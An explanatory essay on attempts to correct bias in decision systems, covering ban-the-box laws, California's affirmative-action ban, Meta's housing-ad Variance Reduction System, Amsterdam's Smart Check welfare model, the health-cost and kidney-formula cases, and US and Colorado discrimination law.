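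The earlier version, *The Equilibrium Effects of Asymmetric Information*, also simulated removing gender from the data. Borrowing fell most among women and people on lower incomes. The reason may be that women repay more reliably than men with similar records, so a lender that cannot see gender underrates them. A bank that deletes gender from its model to be fair could likewise reduce women's borrowing.

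American credit bureaus removed court judgments and similar public records from credit reports in 2017. According to *The Equilibrium Effect of Information in Consumer Credit Markets*, people whose records were removed became slightly more likely to have a credit card or car loan. Among people who had never had such a record, credit shifted away from the parts of the market where records were common, much as it did from group A in the example.

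These results should carry over well to automated lending, because when developers retrain a scoring model without a variable, the model also spreads the risk that variable had captured across everyone who resembles the high-risk borrowers.

### Laws that hide criminal records from employers

Many American states and cities have passed "ban the box" laws, which bar employers from asking about criminal records until later in the hiring process. The name refers to the box on application forms for disclosing a record. Supporters hoped the laws would help black men in particular, because they are more likely to have one.

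Agan and Starr (2018), in *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Racial Discrimination*, tested ban-the-box laws by sending about 15,000 online applications from invented young men before and after the laws took effect. Employers who asked about criminal records were 63% more likely to call applicants without one. At companies that had to remove the question, white applicants got 7% more calls than similar black applicants before the change and 43% more after it. Employers who could no longer see who had a record apparently assumed that black applicants did.

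In *Does "Ban the Box" Help or Hurt Low-Skilled Workers?*, Doleac and Hansen measured employment rather than callbacks, comparing places that adopted ban-the-box laws at different times with places that had none. Employment fell by 3.4 percentage points among young black men without a college degree and by 2.3 points among similar Hispanic men. PBS reports that the same research found gains for older low-skilled black men and for highly educated black women.

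The employment result is now in dispute. *Revisiting the Unintended Consequences of Ban the Box* (Burton and Wasser, 2025) corrected errors in how the original study had recorded the laws. After the corrections, the losses remained about the same in one large government survey, the Current Population Survey, but there was no longer a detectable effect in another, the American Community Survey. The difference between the two surveys was too large to be chance. Other research using the American Community Survey found that black men gained, while women, especially black women, did worse. It also found that employers responded to the laws by asking for more education and experience.

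So there is strong evidence that employers called fewer black applicants, but not that fewer black men ended up in work. Agan and Starr's experiment is more convincing on its own question because the applicants were identical apart from the details the researchers varied, but it did not measure whether people found jobs. Agan and Starr conclude that a ban alone is counterproductive for reducing racial disparity, and suggest combining it with better enforcement of discrimination law or with tax credits for hiring people with records.

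An automated system might do less damage than these employers, who seem to have exaggerated how much conviction rates differ between races. A model trained on accurate data would avoid that error, and developers can exclude race from its inputs. But the model could still use addresses or gaps in employment to predict who has a record, and it would do so for every applicant. EconoFact describes a similar result with credit history, where employers who could no longer check it became less likely to hire black applicants.

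### Does a place at a selective university hurt the student?

Unlike hiding a variable, affirmative action in admissions favours a group directly. Critics say that it harms the students it admits. According to this "mismatch" hypothesis, students with weaker preparation fall behind when courses move at the pace of better-prepared classmates, but might have finished a degree, perhaps in science, at a less selective university. This resembles the case against marginal loans, with dropping out in place of default.

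Proposition 209, a ballot measure, banned racial preferences at California's public universities from 1998. The best evidence for mismatch between students and campuses comes from *Affirmative action and university fit*, which covers everyone who applied to or attended the University of California before and after the ban. Graduation rates among minority students rose by 4.35 percentage points after the ban. Some campuses were better at graduating well-prepared students and others at graduating less-prepared ones, and these differences mattered most for students with the weakest qualifications. Minority students were more likely to attend a campus that suited them once the ban was in place.

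However, in the study's preferred estimate, better sorting explains only 18% of the rise, or about 0.8 points. A graduation rate can also rise because different students enrol. Suppose a university has 80 minority students with a 70% chance of graduating and 20 with a 50% chance, so that 66% graduate. If it stops admitting the 20, the rate rises to 70%, although no student's chance of graduating has improved.

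Following applicants avoids this problem, because it includes the people who no longer get in. In *Affirmative Action, Mismatch, and Economic Mobility After California's Proposition 209*, Bleemer (2022) linked the records of everyone who applied to the University of California between 1994 and 2002 to their later education and wages. He then compared how outcomes changed for minority applicants and for others when the ban began.

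After the ban, minority applicants moved to less selective universities, and fewer of them earned degrees, both overall and in science and engineering. If mismatch had been holding them back, more should have graduated. The decline was larger among less-qualified applicants, who should benefit from a ban if the mismatch hypothesis is correct. Minority students who went to less selective campuses did no better in science courses than they would have done otherwise. Minority applicants' average wages in their twenties and thirties also fell, mainly because of losses among Hispanic applicants. According to a summary by the University of California, by the mid-2010s the ban had reduced the number of young minority Californians earning over $100,000 by at least 3%.

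Both studies can be right, because a few students may have been better matched after the ban even though minority applicants as a whole lost more from attending weaker universities. Bleemer's results better show whether preferences helped the people they were meant to help, since those people include applicants who enrolled elsewhere.

Bleemer also found that the ban deterred thousands of qualified minority students from applying. The simulations in which applicants leave after a refusal rest on a similar assumption. He estimates that affirmative action helped minority applicants more than it harmed the white and Asian applicants who narrowly missed a place. That answers part of the objection about fixed places, though people who think race should never count will still object.

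People made these admissions decisions, but the effect of attending a university should not depend on whether a person or a model chose the student. The size of the preference may differ, however. The study shows what California's students lost when their universities ended the preferences they had been giving, and a system that enforced demographic parity might admit applicants ranked much lower than those preferences did.

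The US Supreme Court ruled against race-conscious admissions in 2023, so researchers will eventually be able to study the effects of ending the practice beyond California. So far they can study only who applies and enrols. The first students admitted under the ruling began in 2024, so most have yet to graduate, and measuring the full effect of Proposition 209 took more than a decade of wage data.

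### Who gained and who lost

Marginal beneficiaries did best when they received something better than their alternative and could not easily end up owing more than it was worth. A university place meets both conditions, as does a loan that keeps someone in work, but a loan that leads to further debts the borrower cannot pay does not. These studies followed people who had already applied, so they largely did not test Coate and Loury's worry that lower standards discourage people from acquiring skills.

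Hiding information could help members of the disadvantaged group who had a bad record, but those with a clean record could no longer prove it. An institution that keeps the information and openly applies a lower cut-off avoids this particular loss.

Most of the lending trials also studied only applicants near the lender's existing cut-off. In Liu and colleagues' model, a loan is expected to lower a borrower's score only if their chance of repaying is below two thirds, and borrowers in the South African and Manila trials repaid more often than that on average. The Nigerian trial approved people regardless of their score, but its loans were less than $40, and its main result came after only three months.

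## What happened in deployed systems

Developers have corrected a few automated systems that were in use or about to be, and outsiders have checked some of the results. People understood the cause of the problem better before some corrections than before others.

### Housing adverts on Facebook

Each time Facebook has space to show somebody an advert, its owner, Meta, holds an auction among the adverts aimed at that person. Advertisers usually set a budget and let Meta bid for them. The adverts then compete on their total value:

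total value = bid × estimated action rate + quality score

The estimated action rate is a model's prediction of how likely a person is to click on an advert, or do whatever else the advertiser wants. If the model expects men to click more often, more men will see the advert, even if the advertiser asked to reach everyone. With housing adverts, this can break American discrimination law, and Meta settled a case over it in June 2022. According to the Justice Department, Meta paid a penalty of $115,054, the most the law then allowed, and agreed not to let housing advertisers target people by protected characteristics such as race. Meta also had to change how it delivers housing adverts, and built the Variance Reduction System to do so.

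The system compares two shares for each group. The delivery ratio is the group's share of the times Meta showed a particular advert. The eligible ratio is the group's share of all the adverts, from any advertiser, that the target audience saw in the past 30 days. The variance is half the total difference:

variance = ½ Σ | eligible ratio − delivery ratio |

Suppose men and women each have an eligible ratio of 50%, but 60% of an advert's showings go to women. The variance is ½ (10% + 10%), or 10%, which is the share of showings that Meta would need to move from women to men. To move them, Meta raises or lowers its bids for different viewers. Meta (2023) says it does this through "pacing", a process it already used to stop campaigns from spending their whole budget in a few days.

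This is close to demographic parity, applied to ad showings instead of loans, and it has no built-in preference for a disadvantaged group. When an advert is shown mostly to Black women, the system shifts its audience towards white people and men.

Of the housing adverts that Meta shows at least 1,000 times, 91.7% must have a gender variance below 10%, and 81% must have a race variance below 10%. Meta takes gender from users' profiles and guesses race from surnames and postcodes. The consulting firm Guidehouse verifies Meta's sampling, race estimates and arithmetic. Meta pays the firm and supplies its data, which include nothing about costs. When the Justice Department announced the targets, it said a court would oversee the settlement until 27 June 2026.

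### Fairer delivery to fewer people

In *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) first examined what the settlement would let Meta do. The settlement's targets count how many times an advert is shown instead of how many people see it, so an advert that 100 men see once each and one woman sees 100 times has no gender variance by this measure.

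The targets also give every advert equal weight, whether Meta shows it a thousand times or a million. The researchers looked at about 33,000 political adverts from 2024, which Meta had shown 1.3 billion times. The 19% shown most often accounted for 79% of those showings, so a company free to leave out 19% of the adverts could choose those. The researchers don't claim that Meta leaves out large housing adverts, only that it could do so and still comply.

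The researchers then bought adverts to see how the system behaves. They used six, for a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and financial services. They ran each one in pairs, once declared as a housing advert, which switched the system on, and once undeclared, which left it off. Each run lasted a day on a budget of $20. The audiences came from North Carolina's voter records, with equal numbers of Black men, white men, Black women and white women. Meta doesn't report viewers' race, so for the race tests the researchers chose Black voters from some parts of the state and white voters from others, then inferred viewers' race from their location. With three audiences for each advert and separate tests for race and gender, this made 36 pairs of runs.

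The system reduced race variance from above 10% to below 10% in all 18 race tests, and to below 5% in 15 of them. Gender variance was already below 5% without the system in 15 of the 18 gender tests, so there was little to correct.

But the adverts also reached 9.82% fewer people on average, and reaching 1,000 people cost 12.02% more. Without the system, the hair advert went mostly to Black users and women, and the system reduced the number of both who saw it. In four of the six tests, the other group saw less of it too. This is levelling down, and the settlement does not forbid it, because it does not require the total number of showings to stay the same.

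The test has some weaknesses. The researchers ran the two copies of each advert on separate audiences to stop them from bidding against each other, so one copy may have faced stiffer competition. They also couldn't see Meta's eligible ratios, so they estimated them by averaging the results of the adverts with the system on, which almost guarantees that those adverts look close to the target. But the estimates closely match the make-up of the audiences. Black people made up 43% of the accounts Meta matched to the voter lists, and the estimated ratio for them was 42%. Only the use of separate audiences affects the cost figures much, and averaging over 36 pairs should remove some of that noise.

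Meta also chose to apply the system to job and credit adverts, which the settlement doesn't cover. The researchers tested this with only the hair advert. Black users received 43–44% of its showings when it was declared as a housing advert, 55–60% when it was declared as a job or credit advert, and 60–65% with no correction. This suggests that the system corrects much less where Meta applies it voluntarily, though one advert is weak evidence.

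### A cheaper way to balance an audience

Imana and colleagues also tested a simpler method. They divided the $20 into four $5 campaigns, one each for white men, white women, Black men and Black women, and compared the combined result with that of a single $20 campaign under Meta's system. They repeated this 36 times with the same six adverts. In the vast majority of comparisons, the divided budget reached more Black people, more white people, more men and more women, and so cost less per person.

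So at least part of the loss came from how Meta built its system. The researchers compared dividing the budget with Meta's system, not with uncorrected delivery, so the comparison doesn't show that dividing the budget causes no loss. They also acknowledge that equal budgets don't guarantee equal showings. Meta no longer lets housing advertisers target by race or gender, so it would have to divide the budget for them, using the guesses about race it already makes.

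One advantage of running four separate campaigns is that they account for race and gender together. Ebadolahi (2025), in *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery*, points out that Meta's system treats the two separately, so it offers no protection against an advert that fails to reach Black women in particular. The system also ignores traits such as disability and national origin.

### Welfare checks in Amsterdam

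For welfare applicants in Amsterdam, the favourable decision is not to be investigated. Caseworkers pick out applications that look wrong and pass them to investigators, who can demand bank records, summon applicants to meetings and visit their homes. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. In 2019 the city began to develop Smart Check, a model that would select applications for investigation in place of caseworkers. Officials hoped to investigate fewer people, find more errors and save €2.4 million a year, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

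The model learned from 3,400 past investigations. It used 15 facts about each applicant, such as their assets and any earlier benefits, and left out gender, nationality and age. It gave each application a score, and anything above 0.56 went to an investigator.

The city decided that a fair model would wrongly flag the same share of every group. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives figures for the original model that show how much depended on this choice:

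| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those who had done nothing wrong | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrong flags, out of all flags | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model disadvantaged non-Dutch applicants on the first three measures, but on the last it disadvantaged Dutch applicants, because flags against them were more often mistaken. The table implies that about 60% of the non-Dutch applicants in this data and 47% of the Dutch applicants warranted an investigation. No realistic model can satisfy all these measures when the rates differ like that. The city chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

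It then tested the model on applications from 2021 and 2022. Experts reinvestigated the flagged applications, with no consequences for the applicants. People without Dutch nationality were 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged than Dutch people, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one. Men were 14% more likely to be wrongly flagged than women.

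The city also ran the same test on its caseworkers, which institutions rarely do. The caseworkers showed the opposite pattern of errors, wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals more often.

### Reweighting the past

To correct the model, the city changed how much each past investigation counted in training. These invented numbers show how such a method works:

| Past investigations | Number | Weight | Counts as |
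|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Western, worth investigating | 60 | 0.83 | 50 |
| Non-Western, not worth investigating | 40 | 1.25 | 50 |
| Western, worth investigating | 40 | 1.25 | 50 |
| Western, not worth investigating | 60 | 0.83 | 50 |

In the reweighted data, half of each group appear to have deserved an investigation, so the model can no longer learn to treat a fact about an applicant as suspicious merely because it is more common among non-Western applicants.

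A developer who uses weights like these treats the whole gap in the records as an error, much as one who enforces demographic parity does. Amsterdam had some reason to suspect its records, because it admitted that deciding what was "worth investigating" was partly subjective. But it hadn't measured how far investigators had misjudged migrants. Its caseworkers' mistakes favored migrants, though that doesn't rule out bias against them later in the investigation.

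After the correction, the model wrongly flagged Western and non-Western applicants in the test data at almost the same rate. The gap between men and women remained, because the city had only tried to correct for nationality. Among applicants who had done nothing wrong, full-time parents were already more likely to be flagged than others, and the reweighting widened that gap. Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, the city's public entry on Smart Check, states that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics, and picked out applications better than staff did.

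### What the pilot found

In mid-2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 live applications through the reweighted model. Smart Check flagged more people than caseworkers had, and was no better at finding applications that deserved it. Its bias had also changed direction:

| | Groups more likely to be wrongly flagged |
|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Women, Dutch nationals |
| Original model | Men, non-Dutch and especially non-Western nationals |
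| Reweighted model, test data | Men, full-time parents |
| Reweighted model, live pilot | Women (by 22%), Dutch nationals, applicants with children |

Nobody has established why. Lighthouse Reports thinks the cut-off of 0.56 was too low. More than half of the cases in the training data were worth investigating, whereas caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of people on benefits, so the model predicted far too many problems. A higher cut-off would have reduced the number of flags but wouldn't obviously have fixed the bias, which is harder to explain. Some of the reversal could be chance. For example, if the model wrongly flagged 10% of 800 men and 12.2% of 800 women, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about one time in six even if the model was equally likely to wrongly flag men and women.

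Amsterdam stopped the pilot in November 2023. Paul de Koning, who managed it, said the city could not "definitely" say that the model wasn't discriminating, though he would have liked another year to work on it. Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, said it would have been very hard to justify an algorithm with so much bias. According to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*, the city gave up the whole project in autumn 2024. The city estimates that it spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for advice from the consulting firm Deloitte.

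Some people had wanted the experiment to stop much earlier. In March 2022, a council of welfare recipients and their advocates told the city that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who informally advised the city, warned that correcting the model for migrants as a whole might still leave it unfair to migrant women, or to migrant women in certain postcodes.

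Stopping also had a downside, because the work went back to caseworkers, whose bias against women and Dutch nationals the city had measured but not corrected. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, calls this "a bit like no decision". A fair evaluation would have compared the live model's mistakes with the caseworkers'. These look rather alike, since both the model and the caseworkers were harder on women and Dutch nationals. The model's extra investigations are a clearer argument against it.

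The pilot shows that a model can pass a bias test on one set of applications and fail on the next, but it doesn't show that reweighting always fails. The result on test data was a poor reason for the confidence expressed in the city's register. The register entry, last changed in September 2025, marks Smart Check as out of use but still includes the claims from before the pilot.

### Predicting illness instead of cost

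Many American hospitals and insurers use software to choose patients for programmes that give people with complex needs extra nursing and easier access to appointments. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used product, using the records of about 43,500 white and 6,100 Black patients at a large teaching hospital.

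The software did not use race. It predicted how much each patient's care would cost in the coming year, and patients in the top 3% qualified for the programme automatically. Its cost forecasts were accurate, and care for Black and white patients with the same score cost about the same, which is all that Hedden's condition for fairness requires.

The hospital wanted to find sick people, but cost is a biased measure of sickness. Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because they had less access to care. Black patients at the cut-off for automatic entry therefore had 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients with the same score.

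The researchers trained new models on the same records, changing only what they predicted:

| What the model predicts | Black patients' share of the top 3% |
|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost, such as emergency visits | 21.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 26.7% |

The new target nearly doubled the share of Black patients without using a separate cut-off for them. A white patient whose illnesses had cost little would also move up.

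Accounts of the same study often cite a larger figure. Black patients made up 17.7% of the top group in the software's original selection. The researchers replaced the healthiest white patients in that group with sicker Black patients from below the cut-off until no such swaps remained, which raised the share to 46.5%. The increase measures how much sickness the software had missed. No real model would reach that share, because the swaps rely on knowing exactly who is sick.

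The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million insured patients. At equal scores, Black patients had a total of 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. A version that predicted a combination of health and cost reduced this excess by 84%, to 7,758.

These results concern who would qualify, not whether the patients got healthier. Allocating places more fairly helps patients only if the programme works, and some programmes of this kind achieve little. *Health Care Hotspotting* (Finkelstein, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) reports a trial in Camden, New Jersey, that randomly assigned 800 patients with very high hospital use to either intensive help after discharge or ordinary care. About 62% of each group were back in hospital within six months. The Camden programme chose its patients differently, so its failure doesn't show that other programmes would fail.

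### Waiting time for a kidney

Doctors estimate how well someone's kidneys work by measuring creatinine, a waste product, in their blood. In the United States, a patient who isn't yet on dialysis can start building up waiting time for a transplant once the estimate falls to 20 or below. Waiting time counts heavily in deciding who gets a kidney from a dead donor.

For years, the standard formulas for estimating kidney function gave Black patients a higher estimate than other patients with the same blood test, age and sex. One common version multiplied the result by 1.159. Patients could start accruing time on the transplant waiting list once their estimate fell to 20, but the multiplier raised an estimate of 18 to 20.9. A Black patient didn't qualify until the unadjusted estimate fell to about 17.3. For someone losing two points a year, that meant about 16 months of lost waiting time.

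The adjustment was meant to improve accuracy, because Black participants in the studies behind it had on average more creatinine in their blood at the same level of kidney function. Accounts of the change often make it sound clearer than it is that removing the adjustment improved the estimates. Inker, Eneanya and colleagues (2021), who developed the replacement formula without race, compared several formulas with direct measurements of kidney function. The old formula overestimated Black participants' function by a median of 3.7 points, and the new one underestimates it by 3.6. For everyone else, the median overestimate rose from 0.5 to 3.9. These errors cover the whole range of kidney function, most of it far above 20, but they suggest that part of the case for the new formula is that people should qualify at the same blood test result, whatever their race.

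The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network, which sets US transplant rules, banned race-adjusted estimates of kidney function in 2022. The ban helped only future patients, so a further rule from January 2023 addressed the waiting time people had already lost. It gave transplant programmes a year to review the records of every Black candidate on their kidney lists. If an old test result showed that a candidate would have qualified earlier without the adjustment, the programme had to apply to have that time restored.

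The Associated Press reported in spring 2024 that more than 14,300 Black candidates had gained waiting time by mid-March, two years on average. One of them, Jazmin Evans, learned that she should have joined the list in 2015 instead of 2019. More than 2,800 of these candidates, about one in five, had already received a transplant. Some of them would have got a kidney by then anyway, so this count doesn't measure the rule's effect, which is the difference between the candidates' transplant rate with the extra time and what it would have been without it.

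The rule also came too late for candidates who had died waiting, and it did not help those who had nothing to submit because their doctor had never ordered the right test or their records were lost.

### How the corrections compare

| | Was the wrong measured? | Level of the correction | Who paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | The gap in showings, but not the harm to people who missed an advert | Group | Advertisers, and people the adverts no longer reached |
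| Smart Check | Wrongful flags, but not what caused them | Group | Applicants wrongly flagged in the pilot, and the city |
| Health-care software | Yes, against patients' recorded illnesses | Individual | Patients with higher costs but less illness, if places are limited |
| Kidney waiting time | Yes, from each candidate's old test results | Individual, for Black candidates only | Other people on the list |

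In the health-care and kidney cases, the faulty number could be checked against other data in each patient's record, so the correction could be made person by person. Diagnoses are recorded separately from bills, and an old blood test gives the same creatinine level whichever formula the doctor applies to it. Meta and Amsterdam had only a difference between groups to work from. They adjusted their systems until that difference shrank, but in Amsterdam it reappeared in the opposite direction.

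The kidney rule still depends on race because the old formula adjusted only Black patients' estimates. Blood test results then show which of those patients lost waiting time. Using both is a more precise way to identify who was harmed than Evanston's rule about past residence. Whether the law allows a remedy open to only one race is a separate question.

Correcting a well-documented wrong can still harm other people. Kidneys are scarce, so each candidate who moves up the list moves others down, including people on dialysis who had no part in the old formula. Their loss is easier to defend because they held their place partly through the undercounting of someone else's waiting time, but it is just as hard on them. Scarcity didn't force the same kind of loss in Meta's case. Imana and colleagues suggest that Meta could require its system not to reduce the total number of times an advert is shown,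 or could bear part of the cost itself.

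## What the law allows

Suppose the example bank offers mortgages, and groups A and B are racial groups. If the bank follows its scores, it lends to a smaller share of group A, and people in group A may sue over the unequal effect. If it adopts demographic parity instead, the 20 people it refuses in group B's middle band can complain that they were denied a loan because of their race. American and European law recognise both kinds of complaint, so an institution can face a legal challenge whether it leaves a gap alone or closes it.

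### Unequal effects and unequal treatment

In the United States, disparate treatment means treating someone less favourably because of a protected characteristic such as race or sex. Disparate impact means using a practice that looks neutral but disadvantages one group, whether or not anyone intended it. An employer can defend a hiring test that has a disparate impact by showing that the test is relevant to the job and necessary for the business, but may still lose if a less harmful test would have worked as well.

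Federal employment regulators have long used a rough check called the 80% rule, under which each group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the highest group's. An employer that hired at the example bank's rates would fail, because group A's 30% is 60% of group B's 50%.

Disparate-impact claims rest on statutes for particular fields, such as employment and housing. The Supreme Court has refused to find a similar right in the Constitution, partly because it feared that doing so might overturn many tax and welfare laws. The Constitution's equal protection guarantee therefore restricts governments mainly when they deliberately classify people, and statutes put similar limits on private companies.

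An institution that uses group membership to reduce a disparate impact can itself violate discrimination law. *Affirmative Algorithms* (Ho and Xiang, 2020) concludes that American courts would probably treat most fairness methods as affirmative action. Some of the simplest methods are already illegal. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act bars lenders from deciding by race, which rules out separate cut-offs for Black and white borrowers, and Congress banned race-based adjustments to job test scores in 1991.

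Greater accuracy is a weak defence for treating groups differently. Women live longer than men on average, but the Supreme Court ruled that a pension plan could not charge them more for that reason. It also struck down a higher drinking age for men, although police had arrested 2% of young men for drink-driving and only 0.18% of young women. These rulings are a problem for people who think adjustments should only correct mismeasurement. A lender might have good evidence that women repay more reliably than men with the same records, and still break the law by giving women a lower cut-off.

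An institution that discovers a disparate impact late may break the law by trying to correct it. New Haven threw out the results of a promotion test for firefighters because they would have led to no Black firefighters being promoted, and the city feared a disparate-impact claim. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled that this was itself disparate treatment, because the city had no "strong basis in evidence" for thinking it would lose such a claim.

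Ho and Xiang doubt that *Ricci* forbids every correction to an algorithm. The firefighters had spent months preparing for one particular test, while loan applicants rarely prepare for a particular version of a scoring model. The Court also accepted the steps the test's designers had taken beforehand to avoid bias, such as consulting extra minority firefighters about the job. An institution is therefore probably safer correcting a model before using it than overturning its results afterwards.

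Developers could also use group membership only in training and hide it from the finished model. That lowers the legal risk, but it can make the model less accurate. Ho and Xiang imagine an employer whose model gives applicants credit for optional computer science courses. Minority students took fewer of these courses because they felt unwelcome, and the number they took hardly predicts their job performance. The model can weight the courses correctly only if it has each applicant's group as an input. Using stand-ins for race, such as names, does not reliably avoid the legal risk, because a court may still decide that the purpose was racial.

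### What the Supreme Court decided about admissions

In 2003 the Supreme Court struck down a University of Michigan admissions system that gave under-represented minorities 20 points out of 150. On the same day it upheld the admissions policy of the university's law school, which considered race as part of an overall judgement of each applicant, without awarding fixed points. An algorithm could hardly use the law school's approach, because it has to apply any preference as a number.

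In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard*, decided on 29 June 2023, the US Supreme Court ruled that Harvard and the University of North Carolina had acted unlawfully by taking applicants' race into account. The majority thought that goals such as training future leaders were too vague for a court to measure. It also objected that when places are limited, an advantage for some applicants is a disadvantage for others. Universities may still consider what an applicant writes about how race has affected their life, provided they judge that person as an individual.

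The 2023 ruling is about admissions, but Weerts and colleagues point out that its general statements about equal protection may affect other kinds of affirmative action. The ruling left one exception, which allows a government to use race to remedy specific, identified discrimination that broke the law. The Court has since agreed to hear another admissions case.

### Corrections sized to past discrimination

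Ho and Xiang had already proposed building on that exception. They argued that the admissions cases were the wrong model for algorithms and the government contracting cases a better one. In contracting cases, courts have let governments give minority-owned firms a numerical advantage, for example by letting them win with slightly higher bids. To do so, a government has to show that it contributed to the discrimination and that the remedy is no larger than the evidence supports.

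The evidence usually starts with a comparison. Suppose minority-owned firms are 20% of the qualified contractors in a city but win only 12% of its contracts. The city would then have to rule out other explanations, such as firm size. If discrimination explained the gap, the city could design a remedy to match it.

Under this approach, the issue with Michigan's points system would be whether 20 points is the right number, rather than whether it is too mechanical. If the university found that its preference for the children of graduates had put minority applicants at an average disadvantage of 20 points, it would have a case for adding 20 points to their scores. The kidney rule is similar because it restores only the waiting time that a candidate's old test results show they lost.

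Measuring the cause of a difference between groups can also show that adjusting for it is a mistake. Wisconsin's supreme court allowed separate models to predict reoffending by men and women, because a single model overestimated the risk for women. But Ho and Xiang note that if courts have convicted women less readily than men for the same conduct, part of the difference in their records is a bias in women's favour, and a separate model would preserve that bias.

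The proposal covers only institutions that have themselves discriminated, which addresses the objection that a bank or university may not be the one that owes repair. It therefore leaves out most of what concerns Hellman and Davis and colleagues. Justice Lewis Powell wrote in a 1978 case that discrimination by society at large was too vague an injury to justify a remedy, and the medical school in that case was too new to have much history. A new company that trains a hiring model on another firm's biased records would have the same problem. Ho and Xiang accept that many biases would go uncorrected, though the Supreme Court has suggested that a government may also act if it was a "passive participant" in a discriminatory market.

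The standard of proof is also high. A Defense Department programme that adjusted bids lost in court because the studies of discrimination used to support it were not robust enough. The proposal mainly concerns governments, so it would not free a private lender from the ban on basing decisions on race.

### When the law protects the biased model

Xiang, in *Reconciling Legal and Technical Approaches to Algorithmic Bias*, warns that the law could end up permitting biased algorithms while forbidding attempts to repair them. The main example is a rule the US housing department proposed in 2019. It would have protected companies from disparate-impact claims over a predictive model if the model did not rely on protected characteristics or close substitutes for them. A model can meet that condition and still be badly biased, because many seemingly neutral features can together reveal someone's group.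 The department dropped the provision from its final rule in 2020, saying it was too early to address algorithms directly.

According to Xiang, fear of liability already discourages companies from looking for bias. They avoid collecting data on race or gender in case someone accuses them of using it. Without the data, they cannot tell whether their models treat groups differently.

Xiang's solution is to analyze causation. American statutes forbid decisions made "because of" a protected characteristic, so a developer could argue that a correction removes the effect of race from a decision instead of adding one. This argument fits mismeasurement well, because if biased record-keeping lowered a group's scores, restoring the points cancels that existing effect of race.

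Judges may not accept a causal argument for using race in a correction. In 2007 the Supreme Court rejected a Seattle plan that used race to break ties for places at popular schools, even though the plan could favour white or non-white pupils depending on the school's racial balance. The Court distrusted racial classification, whatever its purpose. A causal analysis may therefore be most useful for finding a correction that doesn't use race, such as predicting illness instead of cost, as Obermeyer and colleagues did.

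### Colorado's law and the case against it

In May 2024 Colorado passed the first broad state law on AI. It covered systems that played a substantial part in important decisions about matters such as jobs, loans, housing and education. Companies that built or used these systems had to take reasonable care to protect people from "algorithmic discrimination", which included unequal treatment and unequal effects. They also had to assess the risks and tell people when a system was involved in a decision about them.

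The law exempted systems whose sole purpose was to expand a pool of applicants, customers or participants to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination". It was therefore one of the few laws to explicitly allow some use of algorithms to compensate for inequality.

Elon Musk's company xAI sued to challenge the Colorado AI Act on 9 April 2026, before the law had taken effect. *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (Cooper, Weaver and colleagues, 2026) explains that xAI claimed the law violated free speech, interfered with trade between states, was too vague, and denied people equal protection. The federal government asked to join the case on 24 April and focused on equal protection. The Justice Department (2026) objected to the law's duty to prevent unintended disparate impact and to its exemption for diversity.

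The challengers in *xAI v. Weiser* argue that the duty compels discrimination. Any model will produce some differences between groups. According to Gibson's (2026) summary of their case, a company that faces liability for those differences will adjust its system until they disappear, so calibrating by race or sex becomes the way to comply. An executive order of December 2025 had made a related complaint, that the law would force AI models to give false results.

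Companies might well react this way, since it is easier to show that selection rates are equal than to justify unequal ones. But the law required reasonable care rather than equal results, and it covered only unlawful differences. A company could also reduce a gap without treating anyone differently by race, by choosing a better prediction target or dropping a misleading feature. The complaint that correction produces false results has merit when the gap is real, but when the gap comes from mismeasurement, the uncorrected model produces the false results.

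The government argues that the exemption authorises discrimination, because companies could deliberately favour some groups and call it diversity. It is unclear how much the exemption allowed. Expanding a pool of job applicants probably means outreach, such as advertising a vacancy more widely. But a bank expands its pool of customers by lending to more people, so the same words might cover a lower cut-off for group A. Even then, the exemption could only excuse a company from the state law, and a lender that used race to set its cut-offs would still have broken federal law.

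No court weighed these arguments early on, because all sides agreed to pause the case. Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, was uneasy about the law. On 27 April 2026 a magistrate judge suspended enforcement. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* reports that companies would face no penalty for anything they did up to two weeks after a ruling on xAI's request to block the law.

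Colorado's legislators then replaced it. The governor signed the new act on 14 May, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). The differences matter for compensation:

| | 2024 law | 2026 replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination | Yes, with reasonable care | None |
| Exemption for diversity or redress | Yes | None |
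| Notice that a system is in use | Yes | Yes |
| After an unfavourable decision | Explanation and appeal | Explanation within 30 days, correction of wrong data, and human review where commercially reasonable |
| Liability for discrimination | Under this law and existing law | Under existing law only |

Under Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), using an automated system is no defence to a discrimination claim, and developers and the companies using their systems share liability according to fault. The act gives institutions no new reason to compensate for social inequality and does not protect them if they do. It relies more on human review, which did not prevent discrimination in Gaudeul and colleagues' experiment with recruiters and bankers. However, the act requires reviewers to be trained and not simply defer to the system.

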